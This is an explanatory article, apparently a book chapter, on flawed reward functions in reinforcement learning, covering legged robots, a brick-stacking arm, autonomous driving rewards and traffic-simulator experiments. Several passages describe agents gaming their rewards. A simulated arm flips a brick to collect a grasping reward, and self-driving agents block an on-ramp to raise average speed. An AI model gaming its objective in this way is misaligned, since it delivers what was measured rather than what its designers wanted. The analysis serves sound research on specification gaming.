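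Some training code keeps the total reward at each step from going negative. LeggedGym-Ex's guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions* describes an option in its legged-robot software, `only_positive_rewards`, that adds up the reward terms and replaces any negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex turns this option on by default. While it is on, ending an episode early can never raise the return.

Clipping also removes all differences below zero. A slight stumble worth −0.3 and wild flailing worth −30 both count as 0, so training does not favor the stumble. Early in training, a robot whose penalties exceed its rewards at every step always receives 0, which is as uninformative as a reward given only for success. Once a step's total is negative, adding penalties or raising their weights does not change its reward.

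Clipping negative rewards to zero at each step can create a wrong optimum. Suppose a smooth gait earns 0.4 at every step, while a jerky one alternates between 1 and −10. Over two steps, the smooth gait totals 0.8 and the jerky one −9. With clipping, the smooth gait still totals 0.8, but the jerky one totals 1.

A penalty for falling preserves the differences between bad and worse behavior. It has to stay outside the clipped sum, as it does in LeggedGym-Ex, or clipping could erase it. Its size is hard to set. Sabatini and colleagues list the Isaac Lab rewards for seven legged robots. The two humanoids, Unitree's H1 and G1, have a weight of −200 on failure, while the tables for the five quadrupeds contain no such term. For the humanoids, a fall cancels the reward from 200 steps, or four seconds, of perfectly matching the commanded walking speed.

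Whether a penalty of 200 is enough depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, losing 2 points per step forever adds up to −200, so the penalty discourages quitting only if the expected loss from continuing is less than 2 points per step. At 0.97, which Sabatini and colleagues use for one of their algorithms, the limit is about 6 points per step. In the undiscounted table above, the penalty would have to be almost 2,000.

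The LeggedGym-Ex guide suggests a much smaller weight on a fall, between −1 and −10. Its example weight for matching the commanded speed is 1, so a fall cancels the reward from only one to ten good time steps. The code also multiplies every weight by the length of the time step. Because a fall happens only once per episode, halving the time step halves its penalty relative to the other terms.

Others use a large bonus, which keeps the reward positive at every step without hiding differences between steps. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Unitree's G1, gives 30 per step for survival and at most 5 each for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The stated purpose of the bonus is to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

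This reward seems to encourage standing still. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a motionless robot gets the survival bonus of 30, the full 5 for not turning and about 0.1 for speed. Perfect walking earns 40, so before penalties a walker would have to stay up for about 88% of the episode to do better. But *HuMBLE* first trains a policy to copy recorded human movements, with an external force helping to support and move the torso, so the robot can already walk by the time it has to follow commands under this reward.

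A reward function without an explicit survival bonus can still reward standing still. For the G1 in Isaac Lab, matching the commanded turning rate has a weight of 2 and matching the commanded walking speed has a weight of 1. When the command is to walk straight, a robot that stands still matches the turning rate of zero and earns about two thirds of the maximum tracking reward. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) adds a separate bonus that the robot gets only while its forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed.

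The LeggedGym-Ex guide also warns about robots that stand still, but its suggested fix doesn't address the problem. The fix multiplies the reward for forward speed by a test of whether the *commanded* speed is above a threshold, but a motionless robot earns no forward-speed reward with or without the test.

### Scores that are mostly bonus

A large survival bonus also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes they need to reach a certain score. Mania and colleagues cite earlier thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for the humanoid. The humanoid can score 2,500 by standing for half an episode, and standing for a whole episode leaves it only 280 points short of 5,280. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

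For humanoids that stay up for the whole episode, a total of 11,500 is slightly less than twice 6,000, but subtracting the survival bonus leaves 6,500 and 1,000 from moving. The total also doesn't show how long the robot stayed up. A score of 6,000 could mean 1,000 steps at about 1 metre per second, or 600 steps at 5 metres per second followed by a fall. Average speed and episode length would distinguish the two.

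Some researchers remove the survival bonus from the task. *Hyper* (2024) includes versions of the walking tasks that give 1 point per step only when the robot's speed exceeds a threshold, so standing still scores nothing. However, this brings back the difficulty of learning from rare rewards. Bansal and colleagues used the bonus only temporarily. They trained humanoids to wrestle and race each other, and gradually replaced the walking reward with a reward for winning, typically over the first 10 to 15% of training.

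Current simulators make the weights easier to change. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* shows how to load a small humanoid, the Robotis OP3, into the Humanoid-v5 task. The example lowers the height range that counts as upright to 0.275–0.5 metres, because the OP3 would otherwise count as fallen even when standing. It also sets the control and contact costs to zero for prototyping. Scores from the modified task are not comparable with scores from the standard one, although both are called Humanoid-v5.

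## A robot arm that would not stack the brick

A robot arm can get stuck on partial credit much as a walker gets stuck on its survival bonus. Handling an object usually takes several stages, such as reaching for it, grasping it and putting it somewhere, so designers often write a staged reward, in which each stage earns more than the one before. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at DeepMind used staged rewards to teach a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another.

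The simulated arm closely matched a real one in the laboratory. It had nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. At each step, the policy received the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of both bricks, then set a speed for every joint. The arm had 7.5 seconds to stack the bricks in each episode, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

### Four versions of the reward

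Popov and colleagues compared four reward functions by training ten agents on each. Each function in the table includes the rewards of those above it.

| Version | Reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 while the bricks are stacked | No progress |
| Grasp | 0.25 while the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | 0.125 while the fingers are close to the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
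| Full | Up to 0.125 for approaching the brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for carrying it toward the stacking site | Learned to stack |

The rewards for the stages replace each other, so an arm holding the brick gets 0.25, not 0.375.

Agents rewarded only for success could learn either half of the task, lifting a brick or stacking one that was already in the gripper. With the best settings, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 to 300,000 steps. On the full task, however, random movement almost never succeeds, so the agents had almost no reward to learn from.

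The grasping rewards only taught the arm to lift the brick. After that, it earned 0.25 per step wherever it held the brick, whether above the stacking site or at the far end of the table. The full version rewarded the arm for bringing the brick closer to the site, and agents trained with it learned the whole task in fewer than 10 million steps. Sixteen real robots could collect that much experience in under ten hours.

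### Bad grips and held bricks

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasping reward depends only on the height of the brick, so a grip that hinders stacking receives the same reward as a good one. Once the arm has learned a bad grip, it has to risk dropping the brick to find a better one.

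In another failure, the arm held the brick and didn't stack it. Popov and colleagues chose the 3 cm threshold for the grasping reward because only a held brick should be that high. A stacked brick must therefore sit lower, so the arm would lose the grasping reward while lowering the brick into place, before it received the stacking reward.

This looks like a case of a grasping reward that is too large, but the published values rank stacking well above holding. Suppose the arm has lifted the brick by step 50 and would need another 10 steps to stack it:

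| Behaviour from step 50 | Grasping or hovering | Stacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the brick until the end | 100 × 0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| Hold it right at the stacking site (full version) | 100 × 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Stack it | 0 | 90 × 1 | 90 |

Even an arm that held the brick for all 150 steps would earn only 37.5 from the grasping reward, whereas Popov and colleagues count an average return above 100 as reliable stacking. With a discount factor of 0.99, stacking is still worth more than holding from step 50, at about 54 compared with about 16.

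The difficulty is that a beginner's attempts at stacking mostly fail. If a failed attempt leaves the arm with nothing for the rest of the episode, an arm that succeeds with probability p earns 90p on average, which is more than 25 only if p is above 28%. An arm that succeeds one time in ten earns 9, so training pushes it back toward holding the brick. Holding is a local optimum here. (An arm that can pick the brick up again after a miss loses less, which lowers the threshold.)

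By the same calculation, the full version should do worse, because an arm hovering at the stacking site gives up 50 and needs a success rate of 56%. In practice it worked better, presumably because an arm that has learned to hold the brick exactly where it belongs rarely misses.

The ranking depends on the arm receiving the stacking reward at every step while the bricks stay stacked. If it received a reward of 1 only once, at the moment of stacking, holding would earn 25 times as much as stacking, and the reward would be maximized by the wrong behavior. Popov and colleagues were still revising the reward when they saw these failures, so an earlier version may have had this kind of fault.

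### The flipped brick

In the remaining failure, which is the best known, the arm turned the brick upside down and left it there because the code for the grasping reward measured the height of the wrong point on the brick.

In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write that the agent received a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over puts that face on top. One reader asked why the arm didn't then stack the upside-down brick on the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied on the forum LessWrong that the reward was a fixed amount for having the bottom face above 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing. Flipping the brick earned the same reward as stacking it and was easier.

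Changing the weight could not have fixed this, because a flipped brick and a properly lifted brick both pass the height test and get the same reward for it. The designer has to change what the term measures. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

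They attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". That is right for an agent trained only to grasp, because flipping the brick ties for the highest return. Under the published stacking reward, though, an arm that flips the brick earns at most 37.5, far less than one that stacks it. The faulty term created a new local optimum, but a better learning algorithm would have escaped it.

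### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also kept the reward fixed and, in one experiment, started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Agents rewarded only for success still learned nothing, but results improved for all three staged versions. With the grasp version, which had previously taught only grasping, some agents now learned the whole task. Since the reward had not changed, this is good evidence that it ranked stacking correctly and that the difficulty was in learning the task.

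In a second experiment, a controller that could already stack the bricks began each episode. The learner took over after a random number of steps, anywhere from the start of the task to just before the controller would normally have finished. Popov and colleagues shortened the training episodes to 50 steps but kept the test episodes at 150.

With these starting states, the success-only reward was enough for all the agents to learn to stack reliably within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. Rewarding only success also means that an agent can't collect reward for grasping without stacking, and that the designer has no grasping height threshold to get wrong.

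The drawback is that this requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the simulator generate the starting states. Their method, OmniReset, places the gripper at random above the table, next to the object, or around the object in mid-air. It also starts some episodes with the object close to its goal. The policy learns to succeed first from states near the goal and then from those further away, although nobody sets that order.

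OmniReset still uses a hand-weighted sum, with terms for success, the object's distance from its goal, the gripper's distance from the object, smooth motion and invalid states. But Yin and colleagues used the same terms and weights for every task, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table. They report that the exact weights made little difference. The robot learned to pick up the table leg, correct a poor first grip by pushing the leg against the table, and then screw it in.

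This approach takes a lot of simulation. When Yin and colleagues reduced the number of simulated robots training in parallel, the policies made progress from states near the goal but had trouble with the full task. The method also covers only tasks in which the robot moves one rigid object to a target, and it needs software that can find good grasps.

### Adjusting the weight on success during training

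Many simulated tasks still have elaborate staged rewards. The cube-stacking task in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, for example, has terms for approaching, lifting and aligning the cube. The highest stage requires the cube to rest on the other cube with the gripper more than 4 cm away, so the arm has to let go. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, NeurIPS 2024) calls such hand-written sums heuristic rewards, to distinguish them from the task reward, which for stacking is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

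A designer can add the two together, but then has to choose a weight between them, and the best choice varies from task to task. Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), adjusts this weight during training. It trains two policies side by side. A reference policy learns from the heuristic reward alone, and the main policy learns from

training reward = (1 + α)·(task reward) + heuristic reward

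The main policy is meant to do at least as well on the task as the reference policy. The multiplier α starts at zero and never goes below it. If the main policy falls behind on the task reward, α rises and that reward counts for more. If the main policy is ahead, α falls and the heuristics regain influence. For a walking robot, a term for a humanlike gait can therefore help early on without permanently ruling out a faster gait that looks odd.

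Each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more simulated experience than ordinary training. But it has to keep two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation in a 2025 revision of the paper. They also have no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy for the task.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, including walking, flying a small helicopter and handling objects with two robot hands. They scored each policy on the task reward alone, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of a policy trained on the benchmark's heuristic reward. The table gives the average over the middle half of the runs, so policies trained on the heuristic reward score slightly below 1.

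| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Both, with equal weights | 0.84 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

A HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run trained on the heuristic reward alone. The gain is modest, but experts had already put a lot of work into these rewards. Potential-based shaping scored only 0.02, but Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward as the potential. That reward is a sum written to reward single steps, so it may be a poor estimate of future success.

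The gain was larger with rewards that people had written quickly. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying robotics experience, to write a reward for an arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise their reward. One group trained with HEPO and the other with PPO, the standard algorithm that HEPO builds on. The researchers then ran both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. On a scale where 1 is the result of PPO with the simulator's original reward, PPO scored 0.44 and HEPO 0.94. HEPO did better on nine of the twelve rewards, and both algorithms scored zero on the other three.

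HEPO worked well with badly chosen weights. One student gave the penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. PPO scored 0.30 with this reward and HEPO scored 1.68. But both algorithms scored zero on three rewards, two of which had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned more by moving away from the cabinet.

The way α changes helps explain why HEPO couldn't rescue those two. The change depends on the difference between the two policies' task scores, so if neither policy ever opens the cabinet, both scores are zero and α stays the same. The task reward is also zero at every step, so in practice the main policy learns only from the faulty heuristic. An arm that only ever holds its brick would have the same problem. HEPO could help the arm learn more from an occasional successful stack, but the arm would first have to stack the brick by chance or start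 some episodes closer to the goal.

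## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

The walkers that stood still and the arm that held its brick failed because they settled for something safe. A car that can't drive safely, however, should stay parked. Knox and colleagues calculated that most of the published driving rewards they examined do not rank parking above a crash.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten gave its full reward function, discount factor, termination rules and time step, so the team had to ask the researchers for the rest. The survey, posted in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, sets out eight checks for reward functions, several of which need only arithmetic.

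### A crash worth 501 points

A designer can check a reward function by picking two drives that almost everyone would rank in the same order and calculating whether their returns follow that order. Knox and colleagues compared the undiscounted returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space.

One of the rewards comes from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator:

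r = 1·(metres of progress) + 0.05·(km/h gained) − 0.00002·(added damage) − 2·(added sidewalk overlap) − 2·(added opposite-lane overlap)

The overlaps are the fractions of the car over the sidewalk and over the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that leaves the car entirely outside its lane.

| Term | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
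| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The crash scores 501 points more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher. One of the seven is for a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

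Some of the penalties are small compared with what the car earns by driving. CIRL, a 2018 method for driving in the same simulator, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. But it also adds the car's speed in km/h every 0.1 seconds, so a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate that a CIRL car that crashes halfway scores 16,900, while a parked one scores 0.

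### How CARLA measures damage

The CARLA result depends on the scale of the damage term. Knox and colleagues assume that damage runs from 0 to 1, so even a total wreck subtracts only 0.00002 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give that range for the two overlaps but not for damage, and they describe the simulator's collision measurement as cumulative impact. The *Measurements* page of CARLA's documentation defines it as accumulated impulse in kg·m/s. If a 1,500 kg car hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops, the impulse is about 25,000 kg·m/s, which subtracts 0.5 points.

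*SECANT* (2021) also trains a car in CARLA and uses impulse, but with a weight of 0.0001, so the same crash would subtract 2.5 points. Each metre along the road adds 1 point.

The documentation covers version 0.8.0 and later, which switched the measurements to SI units. Dosovitskiy and colleagues probably used an earlier version. If that version measured distance in centimetres, the crash would subtract 50 points and the car would still score about 450. Knox and colleagues therefore seem to have used the wrong scale. Their conclusion still holds, because the damage would have to subtract more than 500 points before staying parked scored higher.

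### Why the trained car crashed

The agent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with this reward crashed often. In traffic, in the town where it had trained, it completed 7% of its drives. It hit a static object every 0.42 km and another car every 0.58 km. When the CARLA team tested the agent again for *release 0.8.2* (2018), it hit a static object every 0.20 km and another car every 0.24 km.

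The small crash penalty is probably not the main reason the agent crashed so often. A completed drive earns twice as much as one that crashes halfway, because a crash ended the training episode and the agent lost the reward for the rest of the drive. An agent that completes 7% of its drives is far from maximising its reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving, which they call little by the standards of reinforcement learning. They also couldn't search extensively for good training settings. A better learner would presumably crash less under the same reward. However, an agent that still crashes on most drives gains nothing under this reward by staying parked.

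The agent hit pedestrians much less often, about once every 17.8 km. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for such collisions could explain this, but their published formula applies one weight to all damage, with no separate term for pedestrians, and a car that hits a 75 kg person receives a much smaller impulse than one that hits a wall.

The formula has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues don't discuss. Because every term measures a change, a car that drives onto the sidewalk loses up to 2 points and regains them when it returns to the road. Without discounting, it could drive most of the route on the sidewalk with no net penalty. With discounting, the returned points count for less the later they come, but the car never loses more than 2 points, which equals the reward for 2 metres of progress. The trained agent strayed onto the sidewalk every 0.75 km and into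 the opposite lane every 0.18 km.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The other two of the nine rewards rank parking above a certain crash, but a car usually faces only a risk of crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate their indifference points. With G for the return of a drive and p for the probability of completing it, driving and parking have the same average return when

G(parked) = p·G(completed) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

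and solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] ÷ [G(completed) − G(crash)]

If the car is more likely than p to complete the drive, the reward favours driving. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) completed drives for every crash. A crash happens halfway, so it adds half a route, and

km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length

The number of completed drives per crash equals the reward lost by crashing instead of parking, divided by the reward gained by completing a drive instead of parking.

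Knox and colleagues apply this to the reward in *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which combines planning and learning to drive a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians. The reward subtracts 0.1 at every 0.1-second step and another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes. A collision at v metres per second subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5). An average successful drive covers about 40 metres in 29.6 seconds, with 18.2 changes of speed. The time limit is 120 seconds.

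| Drive | Time | Changes of speed | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | −29.6 | −1.8 | 0 | −31.4 |
| Parked until time runs out | −120 | 0 | 0 | −120 |
| Crash halfway at 1.35 m/s | −14.8 | −0.9 | −2,326 | −2,342 |

This gives p = (−120 + 2,342) ÷ (−31.4 + 2,342) = 0.9617, or about 25 completed drives per crash. At 40 metres each, that is a crash every 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the return of the crash, but their own terms add up to about −2,342, and only that value gives p = 0.9617.)

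The remaining reward, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Its indifference point is p = 0.8349, which is about five successful crossings per crash, or a crash every 0.11 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, a published estimate of how much drinking raises it. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashes this often still scores better by driving than by parking. Even under the *LeTS-Drive* reward, driving beats parking at up to 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. To lower that limit to the drunk teenagers' rate, the collision penalty would have to be about 4.5 million instead of 2,326.

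The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The simulated car moves at walking pace through a crowd and any contact counts as a crash, while the human figures cover all kinds of roads and leave out unreported bumps. But these differences are too small to explain a factor of 2,000, and the seven rewards that rank a guaranteed crash above staying parked have no indifference point.

The result also depends on the total penalty for waiting. If the *LeTS-Drive* time limit were 60 seconds, the parked car would lose only 60 points, and the break-even distance between crashes would rise to 3.2 km, with no change to the reward function. If there were no penalty for waiting, the car would score best by staying parked forever, because the reward function gives no points for arriving.

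Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe a related case in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. When an obstacle blocks the road, the agent may choose to crash because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. One reward in the Knox survey, from a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, subtracts 1 point per second and 10 for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle would therefore lose less by driving into it than by waiting more than 10 seconds.

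### Terms that reward a way of driving

Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers use shaping terms, and consider two more debatable. The terms reward cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalize them for changing lanes, steering or leaving the centre of the lane. They encourage reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable driver.

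Saving fuel, which people really care about, can also conflict with safety, for example when the car needs to accelerate out of danger. According to Knox and colleagues, though, a correctly weighted fuel penalty is outweighed when a collision is at stake, and using more fuel to stay safe makes the drive better overall. By contrast, a learner that gives up safety to stay closer to the center of the lane has improved only the shaping term.

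Eight of the ten papers they studied in detail use shaping. None of the eight separates the shaping from the true reward or discusses a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only one discusses the harm shaping did. In it, Jaritz and colleagues report that their racing car didn't take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. Only three of the eight report the return of their trained policies, so it is hard to tell whether crashes came from the reward or from a learner that had not found the best policy.

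Designers can also check for missing or overlapping terms. A reward for progress with no term for the passengers' experience does not penalize hard braking. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers that leave out comfort. Overlapping terms count the same harm more than once. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the reward counts the damage to the car twice, and the weight on collisions no longer shows the total penalty for a collision. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, then removing repairs from one of the two terms.

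Even a plausible reward term can measure the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of its route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes, but the two would still score the same if the weight on progress were changed.

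None of the driving agents exploited an obvious loophole, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already removed such loopholes, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error.

### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

Designers usually defend small collision penalties by arguing that a large one would teach an untrained agent never to drive. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre, loses C points in a crash and gets nothing while parked. Driving then beats parking only if the car covers more than C metres per crash. In its first test, the CARLA agent hit something about every 240 metres, so any penalty above 240 would have made its driving score worse than parking. Requiring the car to be as safe as Knox and colleagues' drunk teenagers,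 who crash roughly once every 2,000 km, would take a penalty of about 2 million.

Knox and colleagues proposed fixing this by either starting with a fairly good policy or raising the penalty as the driving improves. In the example, the penalty C could start below 240, rise to 10,000 once the car drives more than 10 km between crashes, and end at its true value of 2 million. The small early penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and it no longer affects which policy is best once C reaches the true value.

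They left testing both ideas to future work. Raising the penalty solves the problem of the car that won't start, but it leaves the learner with very few crashes to learn from late in training. At 20 km/h, the 12 days of driving in the CARLA experiment would cover about 5,600 km. A car that crashes every 2,000 km would crash about three times in that distance, each time with a reward of −2 million.

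*DriveMind* (2025) reports that one of the older methods it uses for comparison learned to drive at close to zero speed. That method and one other only penalize collisions. Under such a reward, a parked car gets the highest possible return however small the penalty is, so reducing the penalty would not help, but adding a reward for progress would.

Another comparison method in *DriveMind* rewards smooth driving and has large safety penalties. It produced comfortable but often overly conservative driving, which *DriveMind* attributes to those penalties. This result fits the objection better, but the reward also differs from the others in its smoothness terms, so settling the matter would require a test that changes only the penalty.

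### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the full survey on newer papers. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues, who cite the Knox survey throughout, still called for a framework to validate driving rewards. They observe that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms.

Driving rewards still have much the same form. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, sorts reward terms by purpose, including safety, reaching the goal, comfort and obeying rules. One term is a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car also collects this bonus, so, like the walkers' survival bonus, it makes parking more attractive relative to an early crash. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026)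 uses a reward that combines progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for leaving the lane's centre, and a final reward or penalty for success, a crash or leaving the road.

The current default reward in the simulator MetaDrive has nearly the same terms. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a car gets 1 point per metre, a little extra for speed, 10 for arriving and −5 for a crash. A car that crashes after 100 metres scores at least 94, and a parked car scores 0. In MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic, hitting a person gives a reward of −1, the same as touching a continuous lane line. MetaDrive also reports collisions as a separate cost, so a designer can limit them directly without tuning their weight in the reward.

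The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or for leaving the road. But the speed term appears to reach a maximum of 1 point per step at the desired speed, so about 15 steps at that speed would cancel even the larger penalty.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assigns −10 to an accident and counts stopping dangerously as one. This is sensible in moving traffic, where a stationary car is a hazard, but it also leaves a car that cannot drive safely with no safe fallback once it is on the road. Comparing a crash with staying parked therefore makes sense only before the car sets off.

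A simulated car can learn to crash to escape further penalties. highway-env's *Rewards* explains that the simulator's developers forbid negative rewards for this reason and scale every reward to between 0 and 1. It also says that shifting rewards doesn't change the best policy, which isn't true when a crash can end the episode.

In this case the shift helps. The original reward gives up to a for speed and subtracts b for a collision. After rescaling, a car at the lowest speed gets b/(a + b) per step for not crashing, and one at top speed gets 1. If episodes have a fixed time limit and the fast car crashes halfway through, the slow car scores higher whenever b is larger than a. So a modest collision weight can be enough to rank the slow car above the one that crashes, provided the bonus for not crashing is large enough.

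Two 2026 papers train a policy by self-play, in traffic made up of copies of itself, and draw some of the reward weights at random during training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts between 0 and 3 for a collision, plus another 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. At 10 metres per second, a crash loses between 1 and 4 points. A parked car scores higher than one that crashes before its first goal, so this reward passes the first check for a drive with a single goal. Its indifference point is still low, because even with the 4-point penalty, and ignoring the smaller terms, driving scores higher than parking if the car reaches more than four goals per crash.

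*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, a point along the route, and multiplies the collision penalty by a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the heaviest penalty is 2 points, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. Some of the recklessness is deliberate, because the random weights are meant to fill the simulated roads with different kinds of drivers. The policy receives most of the weights as inputs, so whoever uses it can ask for a careful driver, and the weights to check are the ones chosen for that use. But even at the most careful setting in the training range, passing nine waypoints and then crashing at 10 metres per second scores higher than staying parked.

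*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions outweighs every other goal. Whether this works depends on how much reward the car can collect before it crashes, so a penalty that is large enough on a short route may be too small on a long one.

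## Traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators: wrong weights under stronger optimization

With some faulty rewards, a better learner does more harm, although better learning would probably have made the CARLA agent safer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by deliberately writing flawed rewards and training agents of different ability on them.

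"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports experiments in a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers fixed a true reward, a formula for what the designer wants, then trained the agent on a different formula and scored every policy on both. The true reward served as the task metric, and designers of real robots rarely have such a precise one.

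### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues built three kinds of flaw into the training rewards. A reward with wrong weights contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to represent the same goal, such as average speed when the goal is short journeys. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

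| Simulator | Flaw | Training reward | Did more capable agents get less true reward? | Was the drop abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
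| Epidemic | Weight | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Concept | Political cost of lockdowns left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight | Penalty for movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Health risk instead of monetary cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. It fell for only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, compared with four of the other five. Nine rewards are too few to conclude that wrong weights are usually harmless, and the result also depends on how far off the weights were. But it fits the walking example, in which the best gait changed only when the energy weight crossed a switching point.

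The kinds of flaw also overlap. Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as a wrong concept, but it could also count as a weight wrongly set to zero. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a reward that leaves out some of what matters can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and takes more resources to get.

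### More capable agents, worse traffic

Pan and colleagues varied an agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, how finely it could set its actions and the amount of noise in its observations. More capable agents often got a higher training reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

In the merging task, the agent controls a group of self-driving cars that join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward is for short commuting times, but the training reward is for high average speed. The cars merge when the agent uses a small neural network, but with a larger one they block the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them on the ramp don't move.

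A hypothetical example shows how blocking the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose 90 cars are on the highway and 10 are on the ramp. If merging slows every car to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp is blocked, the highway cars drive at 30 and the ramp cars stand still, so the average is 90 × 30 ÷ 100 = 27. The ten stopped cars lower the average only a little because a car can't go slower than zero, but their commuting time has no upper limit.

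Blocking the ramp maximizes the specified reward but is not what the designer wanted, and the small network avoided it only because it learned too poorly to find it. Testing a small agent first, the usual precaution, is therefore less reassuring. Because the change is abrupt, a designer who plots true reward against network size may see nothing wrong until the network passes the threshold.

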